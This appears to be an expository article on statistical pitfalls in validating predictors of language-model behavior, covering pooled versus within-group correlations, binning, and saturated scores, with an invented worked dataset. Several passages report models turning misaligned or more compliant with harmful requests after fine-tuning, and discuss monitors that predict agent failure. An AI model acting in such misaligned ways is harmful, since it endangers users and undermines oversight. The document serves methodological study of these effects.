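# Statistical pitfalls when validating predictors of model behavior across clustered tasks

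## What it means to validate a predictor of model behavior

A predictor of model behavior is a quantity that researchers use to forecast what an AI model will do, measured before the behavior occurs or without observing it. The outcome is the measured behavior. For example, the predictor might be the similarity of two patterns of activity inside a model, and the outcome the rate of harmful answers after further training. Validating the predictor means comparing its forecasts with measured outcomes, and the usual evidence of success is a correlation between the two. The observations nearly always come in groups, such as several training runs aimed at the same behavior or several models from the same company. The conclusions the correlation supports depend on how the researcher treats those groups.

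### What researchers predict, and why

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a small set of examples, usually also changes traits the developer did not intend to change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 sample answers for each of 24 traits, then had a language model score the results on all the other traits. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the reverse of what correlations between human traits would suggest. Developers would want to know about such effects before training, so the team tested several forecasts that require no fine-tuning, including the shift in behavior when a model is instructed to show the trait, the correlations between matching traits in people, and the guesses of a stronger language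 model that could read the test questions but not the results. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, study the same question for 66 values.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without training it. As the model writes, the user adds a fixed direction to its activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute each next word. This too has side effects. For example, a push toward concise answers can make a model sound less expert. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) try to predict such effects across 67 behaviors from unsteered text. Measuring them all took about 128,000 generated answers per model.

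A benchmark score, a model's result on a standard test, is a less worrying outcome to predict, but the problem has the same form. Evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict the rest of a model's published scores from five of them in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, with a median error of about four points.

### The statistical vocabulary

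The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. For pairs of a predictor x and an outcome y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The Pearson correlation is positive when above-average values of x tend to go with above-average values of y. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* describes the Spearman correlation, ρ, as essentially the same calculation on ranks, where the smallest value becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. Spearman's ρ is therefore 1 whenever y always rises with x, even if the relation is curved. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1.

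Neither depends on units, which is convenient and also a weakness. Suppose a predictor forecasts 1, 2 and 3 percent and the outcomes turn out to be 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet nobody could use the forecasts as numbers. R squared exposes the failure. With ŷᵢ for the forecast of outcome yᵢ,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

An R squared of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the average outcome, and a negative value means forecasts worse than that. In the example, R squared is about −50. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, note that for an ordinary regression R squared equals the square of the correlation. This holds for the data used to fit the line. On new data the two can differ, and a researcher who looks only at the correlation will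 not notice.

Any correlation from a finite dataset is an estimate, and a 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true value. The 95 percent refers to the method, not to any particular interval. Over very many studies, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this requires all the assumptions behind the calculation to be correct.

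The bootstrap produces an interval by redrawing the data. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes a student who timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and found an average of 9.21 minutes. A computer draws ten values from those ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95 percent of these averages, from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, although Hesterberg warns that such intervals are too short for samples this small. Redrawing adds no new information. It only mimics the chance variation between samples, which is why Hesterberg's rule is normally to resample the data the same way they were originally sampled.

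A group, or cluster, is a set of observations that resemble each other because they share a behavior, a task, a language or a model family. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, use height and weight as an example. If a researcher measures each person in a random sample once, there is no reason to doubt that the observations are independent. If the researcher measures each person at three points in time, the three observations from one person are related, but the usual correlation methods assume independence. Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, adds a second assumption, that all the observations come from one population. Three fine-tuning runs toward the same behavior are like three measurements of the same person, and runs toward different behaviors may well come from different populations.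 A pooled correlation is computed over all observations at once, ignoring their groups.

### Three claims behind one correlation

Pooled correlations are the standard measure of success in this work. Hunter and colleagues judge each forecast by a single Spearman correlation over all pairs of trained and measured traits, pooled across all three models. Liu and colleagues also correlate over all pairs of values, and report 0.45 for their best predictors and 0.05 for a comparison of the values' written descriptions. A pooled correlation rises if the predictor identifies which traits move a lot, and also if it identifies which training moves a given trait most. These are separate abilities, and a user may need only one of them.

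The first claim is that a predictor distinguishes between behaviors, meaning that behaviors with a high predictor value have, on average, a high outcome. A safety team that can audit only ten of sixty behaviors needs only this claim to hold. The test compares one average per behavior, so the unit of sampling is the behavior. More runs make each average steadier but don't add behaviors, so a study with four behaviors and three hundred runs still has four points to compare. The number of data points can be much larger than the number of behaviors. Hunter and colleagues' test of the forecast from human psychology, for example, uses 1,909 data points from 24 traits and three models.

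A developer who has already settled on a behavior, and is choosing between three training sets for it, has a different need. Here the predictor must rank cases within a behavior, and differences between behaviors are of no use. The test is whether, among the runs for one behavior, those with the higher predictor value also have the higher outcome. The unit of sampling is now the run, and a study can test the claim only if it has several runs per behavior with different predictor values. (To go further and assert that the ranking works for behaviors in general, the study needs many behaviors too.)

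A predictor can tell groups apart and still fail within them. Bakdash and Marusich draw hypothetical datasets that share the same overall trend, but the correlation within each person is −1 in one, 0 in another and 1 in a third. *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression* found a similar gap in real data from people who kept blogs and repeatedly filled in questionnaires about their mental health. Across people, forecasts from the language of the blogs correlated positively with symptoms. When the researchers applied the same models to changes within each person over time, the correlations scattered around zero, and for anxiety the average was negative among people with at least ten questionnaires. Blog language could therefore help identify the more anxious writers, but not detect when one of them was getting worse.

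An average benchmark score has the same limitation. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averages 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. That figure is useful for comparing systems, but it gives the same expectation for a very easy problem and a very hard one. Users often need a forecast for a single case. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) want to know how likely a reasoning model is to repeat an answer it has just given, so that a deployed system can abstain, flag the answer or pass it to a person. They report correlations separately for each dataset, which is the right test for that purpose because a forecaster that had learned only which datasets are hard would show no correlation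 within a dataset.

The third and most ambitious claim is that the predictor works on a behavior nobody has measured. This claim usually motivates the work, because there would be little to forecast if every behavior of interest had already been measured. To test it, a researcher fits the forecasting rule on all behaviors but one, applies it to the one left out, and repeats this for each behavior. R squared is a natural score when the rule forecasts a level, because it depends on how close the forecasts are to the measured levels and not only on their order. The unit of sampling is whatever is supposed to be new, so it is the behavior for a claim about new behaviors and the model for a claim about new models, or the model family if the models within a family are closely related.

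*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* uses a toy example to show how much the choice of what to hold out can change the measured accuracy of the same algorithm on the same data. Two healthy people walk at constant speeds of 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. An algorithm has to diagnose the disease from walking speed, with ten recordings per person. If the researchers hold out one recording at a time, the algorithm has nine others from the same person at exactly the same speed, so it is right every time because it has learned to recognize the four people. If they hold out a whole person, it fails on the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and accuracy drops to roughly 50 percent, which is chance level.

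Work on language models shows similar drops, mostly less extreme. Levy and colleagues' forecasters transferred without further training to new variants of a dataset family they had trained on, but needed up to 600 steps of further fine-tuning for an unfamiliar dataset. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that Claude's estimates of benchmark scores explained 50 to 89 percent of the differences between systems on older benchmarks. On benchmarks newer than Claude's training data, its estimates without sample questions ranked systems little better than release dates did. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), forecasts were mostly worse when a whole family of models was held out than when models were held out at random.

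"Never seen" can also mean more than one thing in a single study. Zhou and colleagues test their predictors separately on new questions, new tasks and new benchmarks. In steering, the user pushes one behavior and another changes in response. Either may be new to the predictor, so Ong and colleagues run a separate test for each. A paper that reports a single held-out result should state what it held out.

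### A worked dataset

In the following invented dataset, which is small enough to check by hand, a developer fine-tunes a model toward four behaviors, A to D, three times each, with different training examples every time. Before each run, the developer records the predictor, which is how far the training examples shift the model's activations along a chosen direction, in arbitrary units. After the run, the developer measures the outcome, which is the percentage of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Each table cell lists the predictor, then the outcome.

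| Behavior | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 18) | (1.0, 24) | (1.2, 18) |
| B | (1.8, 8) | (2.0, 14) | (2.2, 8) |
| C | (2.8, 58) | (3.0, 64) | (3.2, 58) |
| D | (3.8, 48) | (4.0, 54) | (4.2, 48) |

The Pearson correlation between predictor and outcome over all twelve runs is 0.74, which looks like success. *Raiders of the Lost Correlation* cites a convention in medicine that counts anything above 0.7 as "very strong". The 0.74 is also slightly higher than the 0.71 that Hunter and colleagues reported, on a rank-based measure, for their best forecast of fine-tuning effects. That forecast required them to run the same training on other models first. The calculation used twelve pairs of numbers and did not account for which behavior each pair came from.

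## How pooling and averaging change a correlation

The correlation of 0.74 across the twelve runs mixes two relations, one between the averages of the four behaviors and one between runs aimed at the same behavior. Separating them shows that the whole correlation comes from the averages.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Suppose observation i belongs to group k, whose mean values are x̄ₖ and ȳₖ. The distance of xᵢ from the overall mean is the distance of the group mean from the overall mean, plus the distance of the observation from its own group mean:

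xᵢ − x̄ = (x̄ₖ − x̄) + (xᵢ − x̄ₖ).

The same holds for y. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all observations gives four sums, but two of them are zero, because deviations from a group's own mean cancel within the group. With nₖ observations in group k, this leaves

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)(ȳₖ − ȳ) + Σ(xᵢ − x̄ₖ)(yᵢ − ȳₖ).

The sum containing nₖ runs over groups and the other two run over observations. Variances split in the same way. The between-group share, written η² (eta squared), is the fraction of a variable's total variance that lies between group means:

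η²(x) = Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if the variable never changes within a group. Dividing the sum of products by the bottom of the Pearson formula then gives

pooled r = η(x) · η(y) · r(between) + √(1 − η²(x)) · √(1 − η²(y)) · r(within).

Here r(between) is the correlation between group means, weighted by group size, and r(within) is the correlation after subtracting each group's mean from its observations. The formula is an identity, so it needs no assumptions about the data. It also holds for Spearman correlations if you replace the values with their ranks across the whole dataset, although r(within) then differs a little from the result of ranking each group separately.

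In the worked dataset, the group means are (1, 20) for behavior A, (2, 10) for B, (3, 60) for C and (4, 50) for D. For the predictor, the squared deviations between groups add up to 15 out of a total of 15.32, a share of 0.979. For the outcome they add up to 5,100 out of 5,196, a share of 0.98. The correlation between the four pairs of means is 0.76. Within every behavior the predictor deviates from its mean by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the outcome by −2, 4 and −2, so the products are 0.4, 0 and −0.4 and r(within) is exactly 0. The formula becomes

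0.98 × 0.76 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.74.

The within-group correlation is zero here, but its weight is so small that the pooled correlation would be close to 0.74 whatever its value. The pooled correlation would have been 0.76 if the predictor had ranked the three runs perfectly within every behavior, and 0.72 if it had ranked them perfectly backwards. A developer choosing between three training sets for one behavior therefore learns almost nothing from the 0.74.

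### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

The two terms in the formula can have opposite signs, in which case the larger one determines the sign of the pooled correlation. In Simpson's paradox, an association in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate this with simplified admission figures for two faculties at Berkeley. Faculty A admitted 97 percent of its female applicants and 91 percent of its male ones, and faculty B admitted 33 percent of women and 20 percent of men. But overall, the university admitted 78 percent of women and 84 percent of men, because 300 of the 1,000 women had applied to the much stricter faculty B, compared with 100 of the 1,000 men. In terms of the formula, being a woman was associated with admission within each faculty, but the faculty with the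 larger proportion of women had a lower admission rate.

The paradox also arises with continuous measurements. People who respond quickly on mental tests tend to be more accurate than people who respond slowly, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Kievit and colleagues argue that such reversals are more common than the literature suggests, partly because people are bad at noticing them. In one series of experiments, participants correctly recognized that the schools differed, that men and women applied to different schools, and that women were more successful within each school. They still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

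W. S. Robinson worked out the algebra for data on places and people in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). An ecological correlation is one between group averages or percentages, such as the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people in each region. The ecological fallacy is to treat it as a correlation between the properties of individuals. In the 1930 United States census, about 10 percent of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with about 3 percent of native-born residents, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation was −0.619. Divisions with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy, even though immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born residents.

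Robinson's equation is the identity above, solved for r(between). It shows that the correlation across areas equals the correlation across people only under conditions that real data rarely meet. Robinson concluded that researchers could not substitute one for the other.

The ecological fallacy can also arise in studies of model behavior, even though each data point is a single run or prompt rather than a regional average. When both between-group shares are close to 1, as in the worked dataset, the pooled correlation is effectively an ecological correlation.

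### Pooling in recent studies

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether the similarity of two languages inside a model predicts how well training in one African language carries over to another. For the task of finding names in text, the Spearman correlations were moderately strong within each of three models (+0.60, +0.37 and +0.51), with 132 language pairs per model. Pooling all 396 cases reversed the sign to −0.18, which would mean that similarity hurts transfer. The reversal arose from differences between the models, as the one with by far the highest average similarity also had the lowest average performance.

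More often, pooling inflates a correlation without changing its sign. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) tried to use students' browsing records to forecast how well they reason about online sources. One forecast, based on the content of the pages they consulted, correlated with the students' ratings at 0.415 across all tasks but at 0.015 within tasks. Putting the ratings for each task on a common scale nearly eliminated the typical gap between pooled and within-task correlations. The forecasts had mostly reflected differences between tasks.

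Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, found errors in both directions within a single dataset. Ogunade wanted to decide which inputs are worth passing from a cheap language model to a more expensive one. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 600 test examples in each of 15 African languages. The outcome was the probability the expensive model gave the correct answer minus the probability the cheap model gave it. The predictors were 27 statistics computed from the internal activity of three models, including angular dispersion, which measures how widely the vectors for an input's words spread in direction, and effective rank, which measures roughly how many dimensions those vectors occupy.

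| Predictor | Between-language share | Pooled correlation | Within-language correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 0.757 | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Someone who screened predictors by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, although effective rank has the stronger relation within languages. (Neither was strong enough to be of practical use. Every method of choosing inputs that Ogunade tried did worse than sending everything to the expensive model.)

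The identity explains the drop in the correlation for angular dispersion fairly well. Three quarters of the variance in angular dispersion lies between languages, so a strong correlation between the language averages could produce the pooled figure. The identity only partly explains the shift for effective rank. The between-language shares are 0.040 for the predictor and 0.126 for the outcome, which limits the between-group term to about 0.07, while the reported shift would require about 0.11. These are rank correlations that Ogunade adjusted for the cheap model's confidence, text length and the splitting of words into fragments. If the pooled analysis made that adjustment once for all languages and the other analysis made it separately in each, the adjustment itself, and not only pooling, probably explains part of the shift. The within-language figure is still the relevant one for choosing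 between inputs in the same language.

Ogunade also tested whether a predictor's between-language share predicts how much pooling inflates its correlation. The relation was moderate (+0.415) across all 27 statistics, but nearly all of it came from one of the three models, and Ogunade withdrew the hypothesis. The identity suggests that it failed because a high share for the predictor makes a large distortion possible, but the actual distortion also depends on the outcome's share and on whether the two variables' group means are correlated. Ogunade recommends reporting η² beside any pooled correlation so that readers can see how much group differences could affect it. Reporting the within-group correlation would be better still, since anyone who can compute η² already has the group labels needed for it.

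Pooling can also hide a relation that a researcher has good reason to expect. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts which combinations of ideas a language model will fail to put together. One of its tests uses two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and keeps only those where the model can answer both steps separately. The predictor, called compositional interference, is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two steps. The theory is that similar representations interfere with each other, so wrong answers should be more common when interference is high.

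On the raw representations, the correlation between interference and correctness was +0.178, although the theory predicts a negative correlation. The representations formed clusters by type of question, and each pairing of clusters had its own typical interference and accuracy. Within pairings, higher interference went with more errors. When the team subtracted each cluster's average from its representations and recomputed interference, the overall correlation became −0.210.

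Lu and colleagues applied this correction to the representations from which they calculate the predictor and left the outcome alone, whereas subtracting group means would change both the finished predictor and the outcome. The corrected score is comparable across clusters, and a developer can compute it before seeing any answers to the combined questions, but it depends on how the clusters are chosen. For the main results, the team chose them by eye from plots of the representations, and for two further models they used an algorithm. The predicted negative correlation also appeared in those two models, at −0.146 and −0.207, so the result does not seem to depend on a lucky choice by eye.

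A second test in the same paper, on factual questions in ten languages, shows a milder version of the problem. Within each language, the correlation between interference and average accuracy across 20 topics ranged from −0.68 for Ukrainian to +0.11 for Vietnamese, the only language where it wasn't negative. Pooling all language-topic pairs gave only a weak negative correlation, because some languages are harder for the model whatever the topic.

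### Averaging into bins

Researchers often sort their data by the predictor, cut them into bins, and plot the average outcome in each bin. The bins are groups too, and the correlation between bin averages is usually much higher than the correlation between the original observations.

The technique matters for a prominent result on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to behave badly on all sorts of questions after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original model's activations can predict, before fine-tuning, which prompts will draw bad answers. The researchers measured how far each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the average of the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activation space. A separate language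 model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the Spearman correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw worse answers.

That figure does not describe single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20 and correlated the bins, so each coefficient rests on a little over 40 averages. (They also report the layer of each model at which the correlation was strongest.)

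A simple linear model shows how much averaging can do. Put the predictor and the outcome on scales with variance 1, and let the outcome equal r times the predictor plus random noise with variance 1 − r². The predictor barely varies within a bin, because the researcher has sorted by it, so averaging leaves its contribution intact. Averaging m observations does shrink the variance of the noise, to (1 − r²)/m. The correlation between bin averages is therefore about

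r(binned) = r / √[r² + (1 − r²)/m].

With r = 0.2 and 20 observations per bin, this is 0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.048), or about 0.67. The 0.2 is an assumed value for the sake of illustration, not the raw correlation in Li and colleagues' data, which need not follow a straight line at all. The result also depends heavily on the size of the bins, which is the researcher's choice:

| Observations per bin | Correlation between bin averages when the raw correlation is 0.2 |
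|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.88 |

The decomposition gives the same answer. With the bins as groups, η(x) is almost 1 and the within-group term almost vanishes, so r(between) is roughly the pooled correlation divided by η(y). In the illustration with 20 per bin, only about 9 percent of the variance in the outcome lies between bins, and the plot omits the rest.

Lu and colleagues report both kinds of correlation for their two-step questions, so we can see the effect in real data. The table gives absolute values because they ordered the bins from high to low interference.

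| Model | Single questions | Bin averages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.210 | 0.885 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.146 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.207 | 0.914 |

The model with the weakest correlation across single questions does not have the weakest correlation across bins. Binned correlations are therefore a poor way to compare predictors or models, even when everyone uses the same number of bins. Robinson noticed a related effect in the census data. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, but the correlation between the percentages of Black and illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine larger divisions.

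A binned curve still shows whether the average outcome rises or falls as the predictor increases, whether the relation bends, and how large the change is in the outcome's units. For some purposes this is enough. A developer who wants a hard set of test questions can take the tenth with the highest interference and expect more failures than in a random tenth, even if the forecast for any single question is poor. But the curve doesn't show how accurate those single forecasts are. A raw correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R squared of 0.04 on the data used to fit the line, so the typical error is only 2 percent smaller than from predicting the average every time.

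A reasonable defense of averaging is that much of the variation inside a bin may be measurement noise. Li and colleagues' main test used one answer per prompt and one automatic score per answer, and those scores correlated only about 0.6 with human ratings. No predictor could forecast such noise, so a raw correlation would make distance look like a worse predictor than it is. But bins also average away real differences between prompts that the predictor misses. To remove only the noise, a researcher can collect several answers to each prompt, average their scores, and correlate those averages with the predictor across prompts.

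Li and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt in a later experiment, for a different purpose. They either added random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to the end of eight questions or paraphrased them, which left the meaning largely intact but changed the evilness of the answers considerably. Within a question, the average correlation between distance and evilness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07 over six tests, even though the team had again averaged the data into bins. A direction in activation space that they had fitted to evilness scores on the original 822 prompts did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. Distance thus seems to separate prompts with different meanings but to be nearly useless for comparing different wordings of the same question.

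The twelve correlations are all negative, but they use the same 822 prompts and come from six base models and four training sets, so they are not independent replications. Any property of the prompts that affects how evil an answer can be could influence all twelve. Li and colleagues considered one such property, how much freedom a prompt leaves the respondent. A request for a poem, for example, leaves more than a request for a translation. Open-ended prompts were closer to the training data for the three training sets in which users ask for advice, but there was no strong relation of this kind for insecure code.

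Before fine-tuning, the average correlation between distance and evilness was only −0.067. The relation was therefore not already present, but open-ended prompts might still give any badly behaved model more room for harm. A comparison with models that were only instructed to be evil is more informative. Across four base models, on a wider set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.08 for the instructed models and −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. The base models varied a lot, however, and for one of them, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning. On balance, the evidence that distance matters is good for insecure code but weaker for the advice datasets, where distance and open-endedness are correlated.

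### Separating the two relations

The most direct remedy for pooling is to subtract each group's mean from both variables and correlate what is left, which gives r(within). Bakdash and Marusich's repeated measures correlation is a version of this with a proper significance test. It fits a line to each group, with the same slope but a separate height, and measures how closely the observations follow their lines. Averaging by group can hide a strong relation, just as pooling can create a false one. In Bakdash and Marusich's hypothetical example of ten people with five measurements each, the repeated measures correlation is 0.96, while the correlation between the ten people's averages is 0.13.

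The test must also account for the estimated means, which reduce the degrees of freedom. These are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for judging the noise. An ordinary correlation over the twelve runs in the worked dataset has 10 degrees of freedom. The repeated measures correlation, with four behaviors and three runs each, has 4 × (3 − 1) − 1 = 7.

A within-group correlation near zero can have several causes. The predictor may be useless in every group, or it may work in opposite directions in different groups, so that a common slope fits none of them. It may also have hardly varied within groups. In the worked dataset, the predictor varies by 0.4 within a behavior and by 3.4 overall, so the developer may not have tried training sets that were different enough. Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting the data by group to distinguish these cases.

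Another approach is to compute a correlation in each group and combine the results. Averaging the coefficients directly is slightly wrong because their sampling error shrinks as they approach 1 or −1. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

largely removes this problem. For n independent observations z has a variance of about 1/(n − 3), so the researcher weights each group by n − 3, averages the z values and converts the average back into a correlation. For the three models in the cross-lingual study, the correlations of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51 become 0.69, 0.39 and 0.56. The average is 0.55, which converts back to a correlation of 0.50, compared with −0.18 for the pooled data. Ogunade combined the 15 languages in this way, with a small correction for the three adjustments.

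The method needs reasonably large groups. In the worked dataset, n − 3 is zero for every behavior, so none would receive any weight. Averaging also hides disagreement between groups, so it helps to report how many groups have a correlation with the same sign as the average. For effective rank in Ogunade's study, 12 of 15 did.

Regression can estimate both relations at once. Instead of the raw predictor, the researcher enters the group mean and the deviation from it as two separate variables:

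yᵢ = a + b(between) · x̄ₖ + b(within) · (xᵢ − x̄ₖ) + error.

In the worked dataset, b(between) is 14 and b(within) is 0. An ordinary regression, which combines both into a single slope, gives 13.7. With that slope, the predicted rate of harmful answers for behavior A rises by about 5.5 percentage points from the first training set to the third, but the actual rate is 18 percent for both.

Multilevel models extend this regression by letting the height of the line, and if necessary its slope, vary from group to group. They are the better choice when a predictor may work for some behaviors and not for others. However, Bakdash and Marusich point out that these models need more data and are harder to specify and interpret.

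All of these methods depend on the choice of groups, and there is often more than one way to group the data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by coding agents, language models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. For a given agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Across different agents working on the same task, the relation was often reversed. Someone monitoring one agent would therefore need to interpret a length-based predictor differently from someone choosing between agents.

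### When differences between groups are the point

Differences between groups are sometimes what the user wants to know, rather than a nuisance to remove. The safety team that can audit only ten of sixty behaviors, for example, should not subtract the behavior means, because it needs to know how the behaviors differ. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* makes a similar complaint about epidemiology, where many researchers assume that correlations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth than correlations between populations.

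Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how the right measure depends on the decision. They study monitors that predict, while an agent is working, whether it will fail. The usual measure for such monitors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. In their example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, and uses no information from the runs themselves, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. Within each task its AUROC is exactly 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

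The datasets that the team examined contain between 134 and 6,306 tasks, so more than 99.93 percent of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC involve different tasks or different agents. A predictor based only on how often each agent failed at each task reached 0.945, in the same range as the best published monitors, whose reported values go up to 0.94. Early in a run, real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when compared on attempts by the same agent at the same task. The team estimates that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks are hard was still valuable, because with a fixed computing budget, using that knowledge to allocate effort worked better than stopping runs that looked bad.

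So a high pooled correlation can be useful to someone allocating resources but of little use to someone watching a single run. For choosing between behaviors, r(between) is a better measure, because the pooled correlation also includes the scatter of single runs. In the worked dataset the difference is small, 0.76 against 0.74, but with noisier runs it could be large.

A pooled correlation also needs to be compared with what the group labels achieve alone, as in the two-task example. In the worked dataset, the average outcome for each behavior has a correlation of 0.99 with the outcomes of individual runs. A developer who has already measured these four behaviors can therefore use the averages instead of the predictor. The predictor's correlation of 0.74 matters only if it carries over to behaviors that nobody has measured.

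## What saturated scores do to a correlation

Every outcome in the worked dataset lay between 8 and 64 percent, but real outcomes often bunch at the limits of their scale. A model may give no harmful answers to 100 test prompts, whichever behavior the developer trains, and several models may score above 95 percent on the same benchmark. Such scores are saturated, meaning they no longer show real differences. Saturation is called a ceiling effect at the top of a scale and a floor effect at the bottom. It can lower or raise a correlation, depending on where the scores bunch.

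### Weaker correlations among similar scores

Any correlation tends to shrink when a researcher looks only at similar cases. Suppose a predictor has a correlation of r with the outcome across all behaviors, and its standard deviation within some subset is only u times as large. If the slope and the noise are the same in the subset, the correlation there is

r(subset) = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, this gives a correlation of 0.32. The correlation is lower because the scores vary less, not because the predictor is worse.

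Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this pattern in a contest between 75 search systems. A language model and human assessors both judged the search results, and each set of judgments produced a ranking of the systems. Over all systems the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 (τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order). Among the top 20 systems, τ was 0.51, and the rankings disagreed on 24 percent of pairs. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the humans assessed only 27 queries. But the 0.89 is misleading for developers who want to beat the best existing system, because they need to compare systems at the top.

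A ceiling makes this worse because it also compresses the outcome. Analysts commonly assume that equal changes in a model's underlying tendency are equal steps in the logit of its rate p, ln[p / (1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit. A step of 0.5 raises a rate from 50 to 62 percent, but from 95 to only 97 percent. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points at 50 percent and 2.2 points at 95 percent, so the same step is more than twice the standard error in the middle of the scale and less than the standard error near the top.

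*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates how informative five benchmarks are about models of different capability. All five are most informative about models below the top tenth of those they cover, and least informative about the best ones. On one benchmark, where the models were close in ability, raw accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability.

### Two clumps and a correlation near 1

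The opposite error occurs when some behaviors score near 0 percent and others near 100 percent. In this invented example, six behaviors fall into two such groups.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Outcome (percent) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 96 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97, yet within each clump the predictor ranks the behaviors in exactly the reverse order. In the formula for pooled correlations, the clumps act as unlabeled groups with a between-group share close to 1. The predictor can only distinguish behaviors that nearly always occur from those that almost never do. That may be useful, but a developer could often have guessed which behaviors were which.

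Rank correlations are less easily inflated. Here, Spearman's ρ is 0.54 and Kendall's τ is 0.20. But clumped scores can still inflate them. With two large clumps of equal size and a random order inside each, ρ is about 0.75 and τ is about 0.5.

One extreme case can inflate a correlation, just as a clump of cases can. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that every automatic measure of translation quality it examined had a correlation above 0.97 with human ratings of English–German systems when the sample included one extreme outlier. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), two of the ten models are clearly separated from the other eight, which are at a ceiling and statistically indistinguishable. A predictor that identified only those two models would correlate strongly with the outcome, even though its ranking of the other eight would be meaningless.

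### Ties

When many scores are exactly 0 or 100 percent, the result also depends on how a rank correlation treats ties. Spearman's ρ gives tied values their average rank. Kendall's τ has several versions. Let C be the number of pairs that the predictor and the outcome put in the same order and D the number in opposite orders. Some pairs are tied only in the predictor (Tₓ), only in the outcome (Tᵧ), or in both (Tₓᵧ). Then

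τ-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Tₓ + Tᵧ + Tₓᵧ),

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)].

Another version drops all ties and uses (C − D) / (C + D).

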